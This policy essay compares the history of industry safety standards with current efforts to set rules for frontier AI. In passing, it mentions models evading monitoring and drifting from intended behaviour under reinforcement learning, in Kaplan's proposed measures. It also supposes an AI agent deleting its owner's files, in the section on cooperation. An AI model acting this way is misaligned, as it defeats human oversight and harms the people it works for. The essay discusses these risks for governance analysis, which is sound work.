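The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that OpenAI supports, would require the leading developers to embed outside evaluators in their development work. A bill from representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have a federal office license auditors to judge whether a company's safety measures are adequate as well as whether it follows its own framework, which goes further than the Illinois law. But the version described in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* does not force a company to act on the auditor's advice.

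In a June essay, Amodei announced Anthropic's own legislative proposal on testing frontier models. The company supports mandatory testing, independent evaluation and government authority to block high-risk models.

In August, according to 高, Anthropic opposed overriding state AI laws unless Congress passed something at least as strong, while OpenAI wanted one federal law to replace them. OpenAI's Chris Lehane suggested that states such as California, New York and Illinois should first pass similar laws, which Congress could then adopt for the whole country. A federal law that cancelled Illinois's audits without replacing them would leave companies with fewer checks than they now expect in 2028.

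None of these bills looked close to passing in 2026. Trump opposed federal legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus "elusive". Democrats will lead the new Congress in January 2027. Bill Gates wrote to members in December asking for a dedicated AI regulator.

### Calls for international standards

Stan reports that the EU and 21 countries issued a joint statement on 22 September in favour of supervising frontier AI internationally. Altman asked the UN Security Council for national and international standards the next day. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, similarly appealed for cooperation in November. In early December companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI signed ten principles that grew out of a meeting with King Charles. The companies promised AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design", but it is unclear whether the principles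 bind anyone.

Hassabis hopes that an American body will become the basis for shared international standards. If passing its tests were a condition of selling in the United States, foreign developers would have to meet them too, and other countries might rely on the results, as many do with American drug approvals. Kahn points out that the requirement would not cover a model built only for a foreign military. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that allies would accept a body funded by American companies, and would reserve seats on it for allied governments.

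A voluntary American body would have little power over Chinese developers. Musk has suggested that leading American and Chinese companies test one another's models, but Thomas thinks Congress would never let a Chinese company test the hacking abilities of an American one's models. In the long run, Thomas favours Google's proposal that each country test its own companies' models and recognise other countries' approvals.

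### The dates

| | Common rules for frontier AI, United States |
|---|---|
| **Need documented** | July 2023 at the latest, with the earlier White House commitments |
| **First written standard** | September 2026 for the Joint Commitment, which leaves the details to each company; the Standards Authority hopes to launch by early 2027 |
| **Most of the market complying** | Too early to tell |
| **Mandate in force** | None at federal level |

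OpenAI confirmed the joint work nine weeks after Hassabis's essay. The Joint Commitment had no deadlines until about nine weeks after the companies signed it.

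## How long the standards took and who enforced them

Most of the industries covered so far had a written standard within about three years of someone documenting the problem. Getting most firms to follow it usually took much longer, and some industries never managed it. Bracketed numbers in the table are the years since the need was publicly documented.

| | Type | Need documented | First written standard | Most of the market complying | Mandate in force | Main enforcer | Disaster first? |
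|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AM stereo** | Compatibility | 1977 | 1980, five rivals (3) | Never | 1993, for stereo stations only (16) | None before 1993 | No |
| **VHS** | Compatibility | No clear date | 1976 | 1978 | None | None | No |
| **Car plugs, US** | Compatibility | Early 2010s | 2010–2012, three rivals (0–2) | 2023, carmakers' commitments (about 11) | None | None | No |
| **Car plugs, EU** | Compatibility | 2014 | 2014 (0) | About 2019, new cars (5) | 2017 (3) | EU law | No |
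| **Micro-USB** | Compatibility | 2009 | 2010 (2) | 2011 (2) | None | Threat of an EU law | No |
| **USB-C on phones** | Compatibility | 2014 | 2014 (0) | 2021–2024 (7–10) | 2024 (10) | EU law | No |
| **Boilers on land** | Safety | 1836 | 1908 (72) | After 1915 (over 79) | 1908, Massachusetts (72) | Insurers and state inspectors | Yes |
| **Electrical wiring** | Safety | 1893 | 1897 (4) | No good figures | Varies by city and state | Local inspectors and insurers | No single one |
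| **Hoverboards** | Safety | 2015 | 2016 (under 1) | By 2023, in shops (up to 8) | 2023, New York City (8) | CPSC | Many fires |
| **E-bikes** | Safety | 2022 | 2020 (earlier) | Not by 2023 | 2023, New York City (1) | City inspectors | Not before the standard |
| **Table saws** | Safety | 2003 | None | Never | None | None | No single one |
| **Standby power** | Efficiency | 1993 | 1996 (3) | About 2010 (17) | 2010, EU (17) | EU law | No |
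| **Refrigerators, US** | Efficiency | 1973 | 1975 (2) | No good figures | 1990, national (17) | State, then federal law | No |
| **Power grid, US** | Safety | 1965 | 1968 (3) | No good figures | 2007 (42) | NERC and FERC | Yes |
| **Nuclear plants, US** | Safety | 1979 | INPO founded 1979 (under 1) | By 2010, on INPO's own grades (31) | None for INPO's rules | INPO, with the NRC behind it | Yes |
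| **Model Context Protocol** | Compatibility | 2024 | 2024 (0) | 2025, leading companies (under 1) | None | None | No |
| **Marks on AI content** | Mainly safety | 2019 | 2022 (3) | Not by 2025 | 2025, China (6); 2026, EU (7) | Chinese and EU law | No |
| **High-risk AI, EU** | Safety | 2021 | 2026 (5) | No good figures | 2027 or 2028 (7) | EU law, not yet in force | No |
| **General-purpose AI, EU** | Safety | 2023 | 2025 (2) | No good figures | 2025 (2) | EU AI Office | No |
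| **AI safety frameworks** | Safety | 2023 | 2023 (under 1) | 2025, on paper only (2) | 2026, California (2.5) | State law since 2026 | No |
| **Common rules for frontier AI, US** | Safety | 2023 | 2026 (3) | Too early to tell | None | None | No |

In 16 of the 20 cases with a date for when the need arose, a first standard followed within about three years. The real lags are somewhat longer, because several of those dates are the latest the need could have arisen. Even so, drafting was seldom the slowest step.

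### What separates the fast cases from the slow ones

Six of the seven compatibility standards reached most of the market, four of them without a mandate. The two quickest, Micro-USB and the Model Context Protocol, used engineering that already worked and needed only a few large companies to support them. AM stereo, which failed, needed thousands of separate stations to choose among five systems.

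Safety standards moved fastest when an enforcer already had the authority it needed. The CPSC could seize defective hoverboards under existing law, so it acted within three months of the first reported fires. When lawmakers had to create the authority, the wait was usually much longer, at 17 years for standby power and almost 42 years for the grid.

Disasters sped up the final step to a mandate, but the whole process still took decades. Massachusetts passed its boiler law two years after the Brockton explosion, but 71 years after the Franklin Institute's report. Grid operators faced fines within four years of the 2003 blackout, after decades of voluntary rules. Table saws injure tens of thousands of Americans a year, but in separate accidents rather than a single disaster, and there is still no rule.

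Private bodies did much of the daily enforcement. Insurers inspected boilers and INPO graded reactors, but both had public authority behind them, because the law required boiler inspections and a regulator could close nuclear plants. Among the safety and efficiency standards, there is reasonable evidence that most of the market complied only for hoverboards, standby power and nuclear plants. A regulator or a law backed all three, although most of the progress on televisions' standby power came under a voluntary agreement.

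These counts aren't reliable estimates of probability because the cases aren't a random sample. Historians and officials write most about standards that caused a fight, followed a disaster or ended in a law, and they write little about safety standards that an industry quietly adopted by itself. The table therefore probably exaggerates how often safety standards need a mandate. The AI cases are also unfinished, so one that began in 2023 can't yet have a lag as long as 17 years.

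### Why committees take years

ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from first proposal to publication. Government rules can take longer. The US workplace safety agency's seven-stage process for a new rule can take 10 to 12 years, according to *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023).

Some of that time goes to engineering and some to arguing, and outsiders usually can't tell how much goes to each. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) separates the two by comparing two kinds of document from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The first kind is standards, including many that the internet runs on, and the second describes an experiment or gives advice without endorsing anything. Both go through the same review, often in the same committee, but companies have little reason to fight over a document that nobody has to follow. If standards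 slow down and advisory documents do not, the extra delay probably comes from conflict.

Simcoe studied 2,601 drafts that IETF committees received from 1993 to 2003. He measured the commercial stakes by the share of organisations on each committee's mailing list that were private companies, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Companies' share of IETF participants rose from roughly 50 percent in 1993 to over 80 percent by 2001, as the internet became more commercial.

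A standard took 774 days on average from first draft to final revision, compared with 595 for an advisory document. Each additional percentage point of company participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, beyond any change for advisory documents. A rise of 30 points added 234 days, or about eight months. The per-point estimate falls to 5.4 days when Simcoe compares only drafts from the same committee, and rises to 12.3 when he allows for the possibility that controversial standards end up as advisory documents.

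The effect was largest for applications and data transport, where companies were inventing new products. Standards with an author from a university or nonprofit also took three to six months longer. Simcoe suggests that these authors had less to offer in a compromise, because they usually worked on only one or two standards and could not trade a concession on one for support on another.

Some of this delay is useful. In Simcoe's model, a committee that waits may get a better design, because the technology keeps improving. The delay becomes wasteful when each company holds out for its own design and has no cheap way to compensate the others.

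Committees writing AI standards should expect similar conflict, since the commercial stakes are at least as high. Their job may also be harder, because internet companies all needed some common standard in the end, while a company facing an expensive safety rule may prefer none. But eight months is less than a third of 774 days, so even a committee with no commercial conflict would probably need well over a year.

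### What happened when chemical companies policed themselves

Publishing a standard does not make firms safer. Researchers have studied this problem in Responsible Care, a programme that American chemical companies started in 1989, after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry needed to improve its image. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite polls showing that the share of the public who viewed the industry favourably fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990.

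All of the industry trade association's roughly 180 members had to adopt the programme's six codes, which covered more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but did not say by how much. Members graded their own progress, and the programme did not require outside checks. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

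King and Lenox's 2000 study compared pollution from members' plants with pollution from other chemical plants. One version of the analysis found that members improved more slowly than non-members. Another, which looked at how plants changed when their owners joined or left, found no statistically significant effect.

*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, describes weaknesses in that study. Few plants changed status, so the second comparison rested on little data. The measure of output was also unreliable, since a plant whose production had fallen by 20 percent might report a value of 0.8, 8 or 80. Companies also chose whether to join, so the programme would look worse than it was if those that joined were already finding it hard to cut pollution, and better if they were going to cut it anyway.

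Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 2,735 plants belonging to 1,523 firms from 1988 to 2001. Because companies chose whether to join Responsible Care, they separated the programme's effect from that choice by looking at conditions at each company's other plants. For example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join, but it would not directly change emissions at Dow's Louisiana plant. If plants like the Louisiana one become cleaner when their owners join for such reasons, the programme is probably the cause.

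On average, plants whose owners had joined did not become cleaner than similar plants whose owners had stayed out. In several versions of the analysis, members' air pollution, weighted by toxicity and adjusted for the number of employees, rose by 7 to 9 percent relative to the others. That would offset about a year of the industry's normal improvement.

Simple averages had made the programme look very effective. Members' toxicity-weighted air pollution, again adjusted for employees, fell by 11.8 percent a year between 1990 and 2000, compared with 2.6 percent for non-members. Judging AI companies' voluntary commitments by comparing signatories with other companies could lead to the same mistake.

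*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), the journal version, uses a larger sample of 3,278 plants. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite it and King and Lenox's study as evidence that voluntary programmes can be counter-productive, but they also note that other researchers have found some programmes quite effective.

King and Lenox suggest that joining a safety programme could make a company dirtier because membership can work as a "smoke screen". If careful and careless companies are all members, outsiders find it harder to identify the careless ones, which then face less pressure. Membership may also help a company argue after an accident that it was following normal practice.

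The results for accidents are better. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used similar methods on 2,963 plants and found that membership made accidents less likely. This may be because a company pays for much of the damage when its plant explodes. The same researchers' slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, put the American industry's losses from accidents at $3 billion to $5 billion a year. Pollution mostly harms other people, who may never find out where it came from.

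The association tightened the programme after the period these studies cover. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a security programme with outside verification, as an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, every member needed certification from an independent auditor.

King writes for the Tuck School of Business that a federal government report credited King and Lenox's research with directly helping the programme achieve its promise. But certification achieves less if the auditor checks only that a procedure exists, and not how much waste a plant produces. The same applies to audits of AI companies' frameworks.

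### Promising enough to avoid a law

Industries may start such programmes in response to public distrust or the threat of new laws. Nash compared trade associations' environmental codes and found such codes only in industries that the public considered dangerous, untrustworthy or unable to control themselves. Those industries are also the most likely to face new laws.

The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett turned this into a formal theory in 2000. Getting a law passed takes campaigners time and money, so an industry can sometimes prevent one by improving just enough that the campaign is no longer worth the effort.

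Suppose a law would force an industry to cut pollution by 10 units. Each unit cut is worth 1 to the neighbours, and campaigning for the law would cost them 4. If the industry voluntarily cuts 6 units, the law would add only 4 more, which no longer justifies the campaign, and the industry avoids the last 4 units of cuts. The neighbours are no worse off, because winning the law would also have left them with a net gain of 6. The industry would have to cut 9 units to prevent a campaign that cost only 1, and would have no reason to cut any if campaigning cost 10 or more.

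Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found some support for this theory in data showing that toxic releases fell more where membership of conservation groups had grown. The theory also fits the phone makers, which offered less in 2018 than in 2009, after the Commission had gone years without carrying out its threat.

But the example treats an industry as if it were one company. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the cost of failing to self-regulate often falls on the whole industry, so each firm can leave the effort to the others. And if campaigners can't tell whether the cuts are real, a convincing promise may stop the campaign just as well as real cuts would, and it costs much less.

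Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied what makes companies keep such promises, using data on American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some of these sites had committed to finding and correcting their own violations. They were more likely to follow through if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were also more likely to if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through.

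A threat may persuade companies to make promises but do little to make them keep those promises. Regular inspection seems to work better for that. This matters for AI because several of the commitments since 2023 came out of meetings with governments that had no inspectors to send afterwards.

### Three years at AI's pace

The EU's first standard for high-risk AI took 41 months to go from the Commission's request to its legal listing. AI models change a great deal in that time. METR measures their progress with a "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's mainly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to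 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

Three years contain ten periods of 3.6 months. Ten doublings multiply the time horizon by 2¹⁰, or 1,024:

| Time to write the standard | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| **10 months, about the time for the EU's general-purpose AI code** | 2.8 | 7 times |
| **774 days, the average internet standard in Simcoe's study** | 7.1 | About 130 times |
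| **3 years, a typical ISO standard** | 10 | 1,024 times |
| **41 months, the EU's first standard for high-risk AI** | 11.4 | About 2,700 times |

If a committee began work when models could manage 27-hour tasks and finished three years later, its standard would apply to models that could manage tasks of about 27,600 hours, or nearly 14 years of full-time work for one person.

This calculation is only an illustration, because nobody knows whether the trend will last for ten more doublings, and small changes in the rate matter a lot over three years. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on each task and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent. But a doubling time 10 percent longer would give growth of about 545 times, and one 10 percent shorter about 2,200 times. The horizons are less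 certain than the trend. A systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

A model that can complete tasks 1,000 times longer is not necessarily 1,000 times more capable or dangerous. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

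AI systems can also perform much better on tests than at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates derived from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam had no comparable data from Anthropic, so the gap there could be different. Even if performance at work lags far behind performance on tests, it is still changing quickly for a standards committee that needs three years.

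How much this matters depends on what a standard contains. Narayanan and colleagues warn that a standard tied to one design of AI system may not stay useful for long. A rule about who in a company can stop a release should stay useful much longer. Tests of dangerous abilities are likely to go out of date fastest, because a set of 100 hacking tasks can no longer distinguish between models once they all solve every task.

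## The case for and against waiting for voluntary convergence in AI

A standard that takes three years to write may be out of date by the time it is finished, and a law based on it may be even harder to correct. This is the best reason to leave AI standards to the companies and committees that write them. But most safety standards in other industries spread slowly, or not at all, until someone could penalise firms for ignoring them. People who have studied the problem draw at least four different conclusions.

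### Private standards as the second-best option

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, make the fullest case for private standards, though they don't claim that the approach is ideal. They compare private standards with the regulation that governments actually produce, because no system is expert, democratic, fast and cheap to enforce all at once.

Supporters of waiting see four advantages. Firms can try several approaches at once and drop the bad ones, people who build AI know more about it than officials do, committees can revise a standard without a legislature, and standards cross borders more easily than laws. Wi-Fi became the usual way of connecting devices to a local network because it had better range and speed than Bluetooth, which many people had expected to win. The US government did worse when it promoted the Clipper Chip, an encryption system that gave the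 police a way to decrypt communications. Few people adopted it, a researcher found serious flaws, and the government abandoned it within a few years.

Mueller and Yoo concede that firms have less reason to adopt a standard that costs money and brings no quick benefit, such as one that reduces bias. They expect three pressures to make up for this: the threat of regulation, existing law on negligence and discrimination, and public anger at any company that chooses a lenient committee over a more open one.

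The earlier cases support only part of this. Wi-Fi is a compatibility standard, so its success is weak evidence about safety standards. The threat of a law persuaded phone makers to act in 2009 but was much less effective by 2018. The table-saw committee went more than twenty years without requiring a blade brake, despite public anger. Committees can also be slow, as the EU's standards for high-risk AI showed.

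However, Mueller and Yoo would still have the government enforce companies' commitments, police anticompetitive behaviour and act against firms that falsely say they follow a standard. This is fairly close to California's SB 53, which also lets companies write their own rules and penalises false statements about them. Supporters of private standards and supporters of light regulation therefore disagree less than they seem to.

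### Self-regulation as a first step

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) calls industry self-regulation "an important first step" but says it is unlikely to provide enough protection. Its 24 authors included staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not every author endorsed every claim.

"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" gives three reasons why frontier AI is hard to govern. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, a company may be unable to prevent misuse of a model it has released, and models can spread quickly. These features make the usual response to a bad product, waiting for the first accidents and then withdrawing it, less effective. Ten companies recalled half a million hoverboards, but a model can't be recalled once people have copied it to their own computers.

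Anderljung and colleagues want processes for writing and updating standards, reporting rules that let regulators see what developers are doing, and a way to enforce the standards. A supervisory authority could penalise violations, or developers could need a licence to release a model and perhaps even to train one. The first standards would require risk assessments, outside scrutiny, release decisions based on the assessed risk, and continued monitoring after release.

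The record since 2023 mostly supports the case against waiting. AI companies published safety frameworks quickly, but they kept their promises to the White House unevenly and later weakened their promises to pause development. Voluntary standards for the power grid followed a similar course for much longer. The best counterexample is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's own safety body, but a federal regulator could close the plants INPO inspected.

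Those cases support some government backing more than they support licensing in particular. European television makers cut standby power by about two-thirds under a voluntary agreement backed only by the possibility of a law. Licensing also requires a regulator to decide which models are safe enough to release, and it is much less clear that anyone can do that well for AI.

### Private regulators that compete

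Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, an earlier version of the argument in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a division of labour:

1. The government decides what outcomes AI companies must achieve.
2. It licenses private regulators, which may be businesses or nonprofits, to pursue those outcomes.
3. Each AI company must buy oversight from one of them.
4. The private regulators compete by finding cheaper or better ways to achieve the outcomes.
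5. The government checks the private regulators and can discipline those that fail.

This would bring private money and talent into regulation without letting companies choose their own goals. Clark worked at OpenAI when he co-wrote the paper, and he later co-founded Anthropic.

An AI company may hire the most lenient private regulator. Suppose leniency brings a regulator an extra $10 million in business, and losing its licence would cost it $100 million. To make leniency unprofitable, the government would have to catch and remove more than one in ten lenient regulators, which it can do only if it can tell whether their clients are achieving the required outcomes.

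Clark and Hadfield examine this problem through two failures of similar arrangements: the credit-rating agencies before 2008 and the oversight of Boeing's 737 MAX. They find more hopeful lessons in private certification of medical devices and in British legal services. Boiler safety offers some further support for private regulation, since insurers' inspectors did much of the checking under state law. But a private AI regulator would lack the kind of detailed code that boiler inspectors applied, and in most years there would be no accident, like a burst boiler, to show that it had done badly.

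### Standards that follow the leaders

Cihon, whose 2019 report distinguished network standards from enforced ones, has since stressed that it is hard for standards to influence the leading companies in a field. Standards usually spread the leaders' good practice to everyone else. That raises the minimum but does little about dangers that only the leaders face, and frontier AI produces many of these. He still favours standards and has suggested a separate body for AI safety, much like the planned Standards Authority.

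Some critics of a 2022 proposal for standards on transformative AI, meaning AI that could reshape society, argued that a safe developer would have to go well beyond any written standard, so compliance might distract it from more important work. They also argued that standards could slow the most responsible companies while the least responsible ignored them.

As Cihon describes, the hoverboard standard worked by forcing low-quality manufacturers to copy decent ones. Voluntary AI frameworks have not had even this effect, since Mistral and Z.ai still had no full framework in 2026. Leading companies can also learn from a shared scheme if they inspect one another closely, as nuclear operators did through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

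Committees can also choose the wrong practice. In the 1980s ISO planned a set of network standards called OSI in advance, with many governments' support. Mueller and Yoo describe the result as too complex to be practical. The engineers of the Internet Engineering Task Force approved protocols only after seeing them work, and those protocols became the internet's standards. A premature safety standard could do more harm than OSI, because it might lead people to trust an unsafe system. But waiting for proven methods leaves the public exposed to the danger in the meantime.

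### The dispute over perplexity

AI companies have no agreed measure of safety, or even of how capable a model is, whereas boiler inspectors had pressure gauges and appliance inspectors had watt meters. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic argued in public about what to measure, though both say they want limits.

OpenAI's candidate was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. If two tokens had probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, the geometric mean is 0.25 and the perplexity is 4, the same as guessing among four equally likely tokens. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. Lower values of both mean better prediction.

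On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity to "inform shared safety standards", as quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Under his proposal, companies would set common limits based on perplexity and other measures, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures, although this helped competitors see where the company stood.

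In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with safeguards required before each step up. Downes (2026), in a short commentary of the same title, called this a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is a little unfair, since a company that could not show it had the safeguards would have to stop. But OpenAI had not yet proposed a numerical threshold for stopping.

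Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve, but found three problems with using loss as a limit.

Loss describes a model after pretraining, when it has learned to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code. These are the figures Kaplan used, as reported in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026):

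| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score for overall ability |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| **o1** | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| **GPT-4.5** | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| **o3** | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model.

Companies could also easily manipulate the number. If they agreed not to go below a perplexity of 3 on a set of computer code, one company might leave some code out of pretraining and teach the model to program later through reinforcement learning. It could then report a perplexity of 3.2 and still sell a model that programs just as well.

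Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

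Kaplan's objections are strong, but each of his additional measures would be harder to define than perplexity, and even perplexity is not yet comparable across companies. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of their loss curves can be compared. A common set of test text could fix this, but someone would have to keep it secret from the companies.

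The exchange was useful because two rivals voluntarily published data that they normally guard. It also shows how early the work is, since AI safety still lacks an agreed unit of measurement. Standby power already had the watt when its one-watt target was set, although there was not yet agreement on what counted as standby.

### Why AI companies may find it harder to cooperate

Agreement should be easier when only a few companies lead, because each can watch the others and retaliate. In the simple repeated game, where cheating gained a firm just 1, it would keep to a safety standard if it valued next year's profit at least half as much as this year's. If cheating brought a lead worth 10, that threshold would rise to about 91 percent. Companies that think a few months' lead could decide the whole race are therefore unlikely to keep an unenforced agreement. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing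 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon discover how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree.

The companies would also bear only part of the damage their AI causes. Responsible Care reduced chemical companies' accidents, which cost them a great deal, but not their pollution, which mostly harmed others. An AI agent that deletes its owner's files is like those accidents, but a model that helps a stranger plan an attack is more like the pollution, especially if nobody can prove which model the attacker used.

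Some developers will stay outside any agreement. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that reportedly matched advanced Western ones with much less computing power, though analysts dispute estimates of its cost. An American standards group can't make DeepSeek join, so a careful company can argue that its own restraint achieves little.

Open models are an argument against relying on national laws as well as voluntary agreements. Control over access to a large market gave the EU power over Apple's phones, but people can download an open model without going through a shop, much as some e-bike riders order batteries directly from overseas. A law could still cover companies that host the model or build products on it, but it would probably not reach someone running it at home.

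### What insurers, buyers and courts enforce

Markets might discipline AI companies without a new law. Insurers did this for boilers by inspecting them, but many have begun by avoiding AI risks instead. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional wording that excludes harm caused by generative AI from general business liability cover. An insurer that uses this wording has no reason to inspect a customer's AI.

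Some specialists do offer cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, links insurance for AI agents to tests and audits against its own standard. This is closer to the boiler model and could reduce ordinary failures, such as an agent giving a customer false information.

Insurance works less well for rare disasters. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point. The precaution is worth $100 million to society, but an insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million saves only $500,000 on average, so it will not offer a discount close to the $10 million cost.

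A lawsuit could make the company itself pay, but only up to what it owns. If it had $500 million in assets, taking the precaution would save it at most $5 million on average, so it would still skip it. A company able to pay the full $10 billion would take the precaution if it expected courts to hold it responsible more than one time in ten. Liability therefore puts the most pressure on large developers whose models cause harm that courts can trace.

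Lawsuits over chatbots and teenagers fit this pattern. In August 2025, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, and the company introduced parental controls the next month. Character.AI, which faced similar suits, stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters that November. Regulators and journalists were also pressing both companies, so the lawsuits explain only part of these changes. Each case had an identifiable victim and a record of what the chatbot had written, both of which may be missing after a cyberattack.

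Large buyers can protect people outside their own companies if they choose to. After a fire in 2012 and a building collapse in 2013 killed garment workers in Bangladesh, American and European retailers used their contracts to demand safer factories. Clark and Hadfield note that the European agreement let outside arbitrators enforce the retailers' promises and gave unions seats on its board. It took many deaths and much publicity to produce that agreement.

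Buyers of AI have more reason to protect their own data and reputation, and a supplier's documents are often enough to satisfy them. The US government's priorities may also differ from those of safety researchers. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards for truthfulness and political neutrality. The order did not address whether models could help with cyberattacks or weapons.

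Many suppliers answer buyers' questions with a certificate. Anthropic, for example, has held one for ISO/IEC 42001 since January 2025. The certificate is useful evidence that an outside auditor found the company has a system for managing AI risks, but the standard doesn't limit what a model may do.

| | What it mainly encourages |
|---|---|
| **Insurance exclusions** | Neither safety nor paperwork, unless customers then seek specialist cover |
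| **Insurance with testing** | Safety, for losses below the policy limit |
| **Large buyers' contracts** | Protection for the buyer, often through paperwork |
| **Lawsuits** | Safety, when victims can trace the harm and the company can pay |
| **ISO/IEC 42001 certificates** | Mostly paperwork |

Existing law can push companies to document their AI more honestly. Mueller and Yoo point out that the Federal Trade Commission has already acted against companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. But if a standard consists mainly of procedures, and following it helps a company in court, the company might reduce its legal risk without making its model much safer.

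### Which mandates would be premature?

The usual objection to a mandate is that nobody knows enough yet to write a good one. How convincing this is depends on what the law would require:

| | What lawmakers need to know first | Likely result of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| **A duty to disclose** | Which companies and risks matter | Companies publish unhelpful documents |
| **A duty to be audited** | What to check and who is qualified to check it | Companies pay for audits that find little |
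| **A fixed technical limit** | What to measure and what level is dangerous | Companies meet the limit with dangerous models, or abandon safe ones |

The objection is strongest for fixed limits. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, warned in early 2025 that tests of AI capabilities were "not on track" for the role that governance proposals gave them. Tests also become outdated quickly. On MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 86.4 percent in 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2 percent in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so legitimate scores can't go much above 93 percent. If a 2020 law had required special safeguards for models scoring above 80 percent, it might have seemed cautious. Within three years it would have covered GPT-4, and by 2025 it could barely have distinguished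 one leading model from another.

The objection is much weaker against mandatory disclosure. Companies can report their tests before anyone agrees on the best test, and the reports help researchers find better ones. A badly designed disclosure law wastes some staff time but does not force every company to build the same thing. Audits fall in between, because if auditors only compare a company with its own promises, they don't need a common danger threshold, but they do need skills that few people outside the companies have.

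Even a disclosure law needs a rule for who must disclose, and that rule can go out of date. The EU presumes that models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations pose systemic risk, while California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. California's vetoed SB 1047 also used 10²⁶, and Mueller and Yoo recall that commentators declared that threshold obsolete when DeepSeek released R1, months after the veto.

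There is now better evidence for their concern. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including models that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in a training run (机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026)). California's definition may miss some of the most capable models, depending on how the state counts later training. Lawmakers could avoid this by relying more on a company's size and its models' measured abilities. Perplexity might be more useful for deciding which models the definition covers than as a limit, because a mistake would lead to an unnecessary report rather than an unnecessary halt.

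Lawmakers can also give a regulator the power to set limits even if no one yet knows what the limits should be. The CPSC had such power over hoverboards, and the Commission has it over charging sockets. An AI regulator might set a poor limit too early or never set one. But if good tests appeared or a serious accident happened, the regulator would not have to wait years for a legislature to act.
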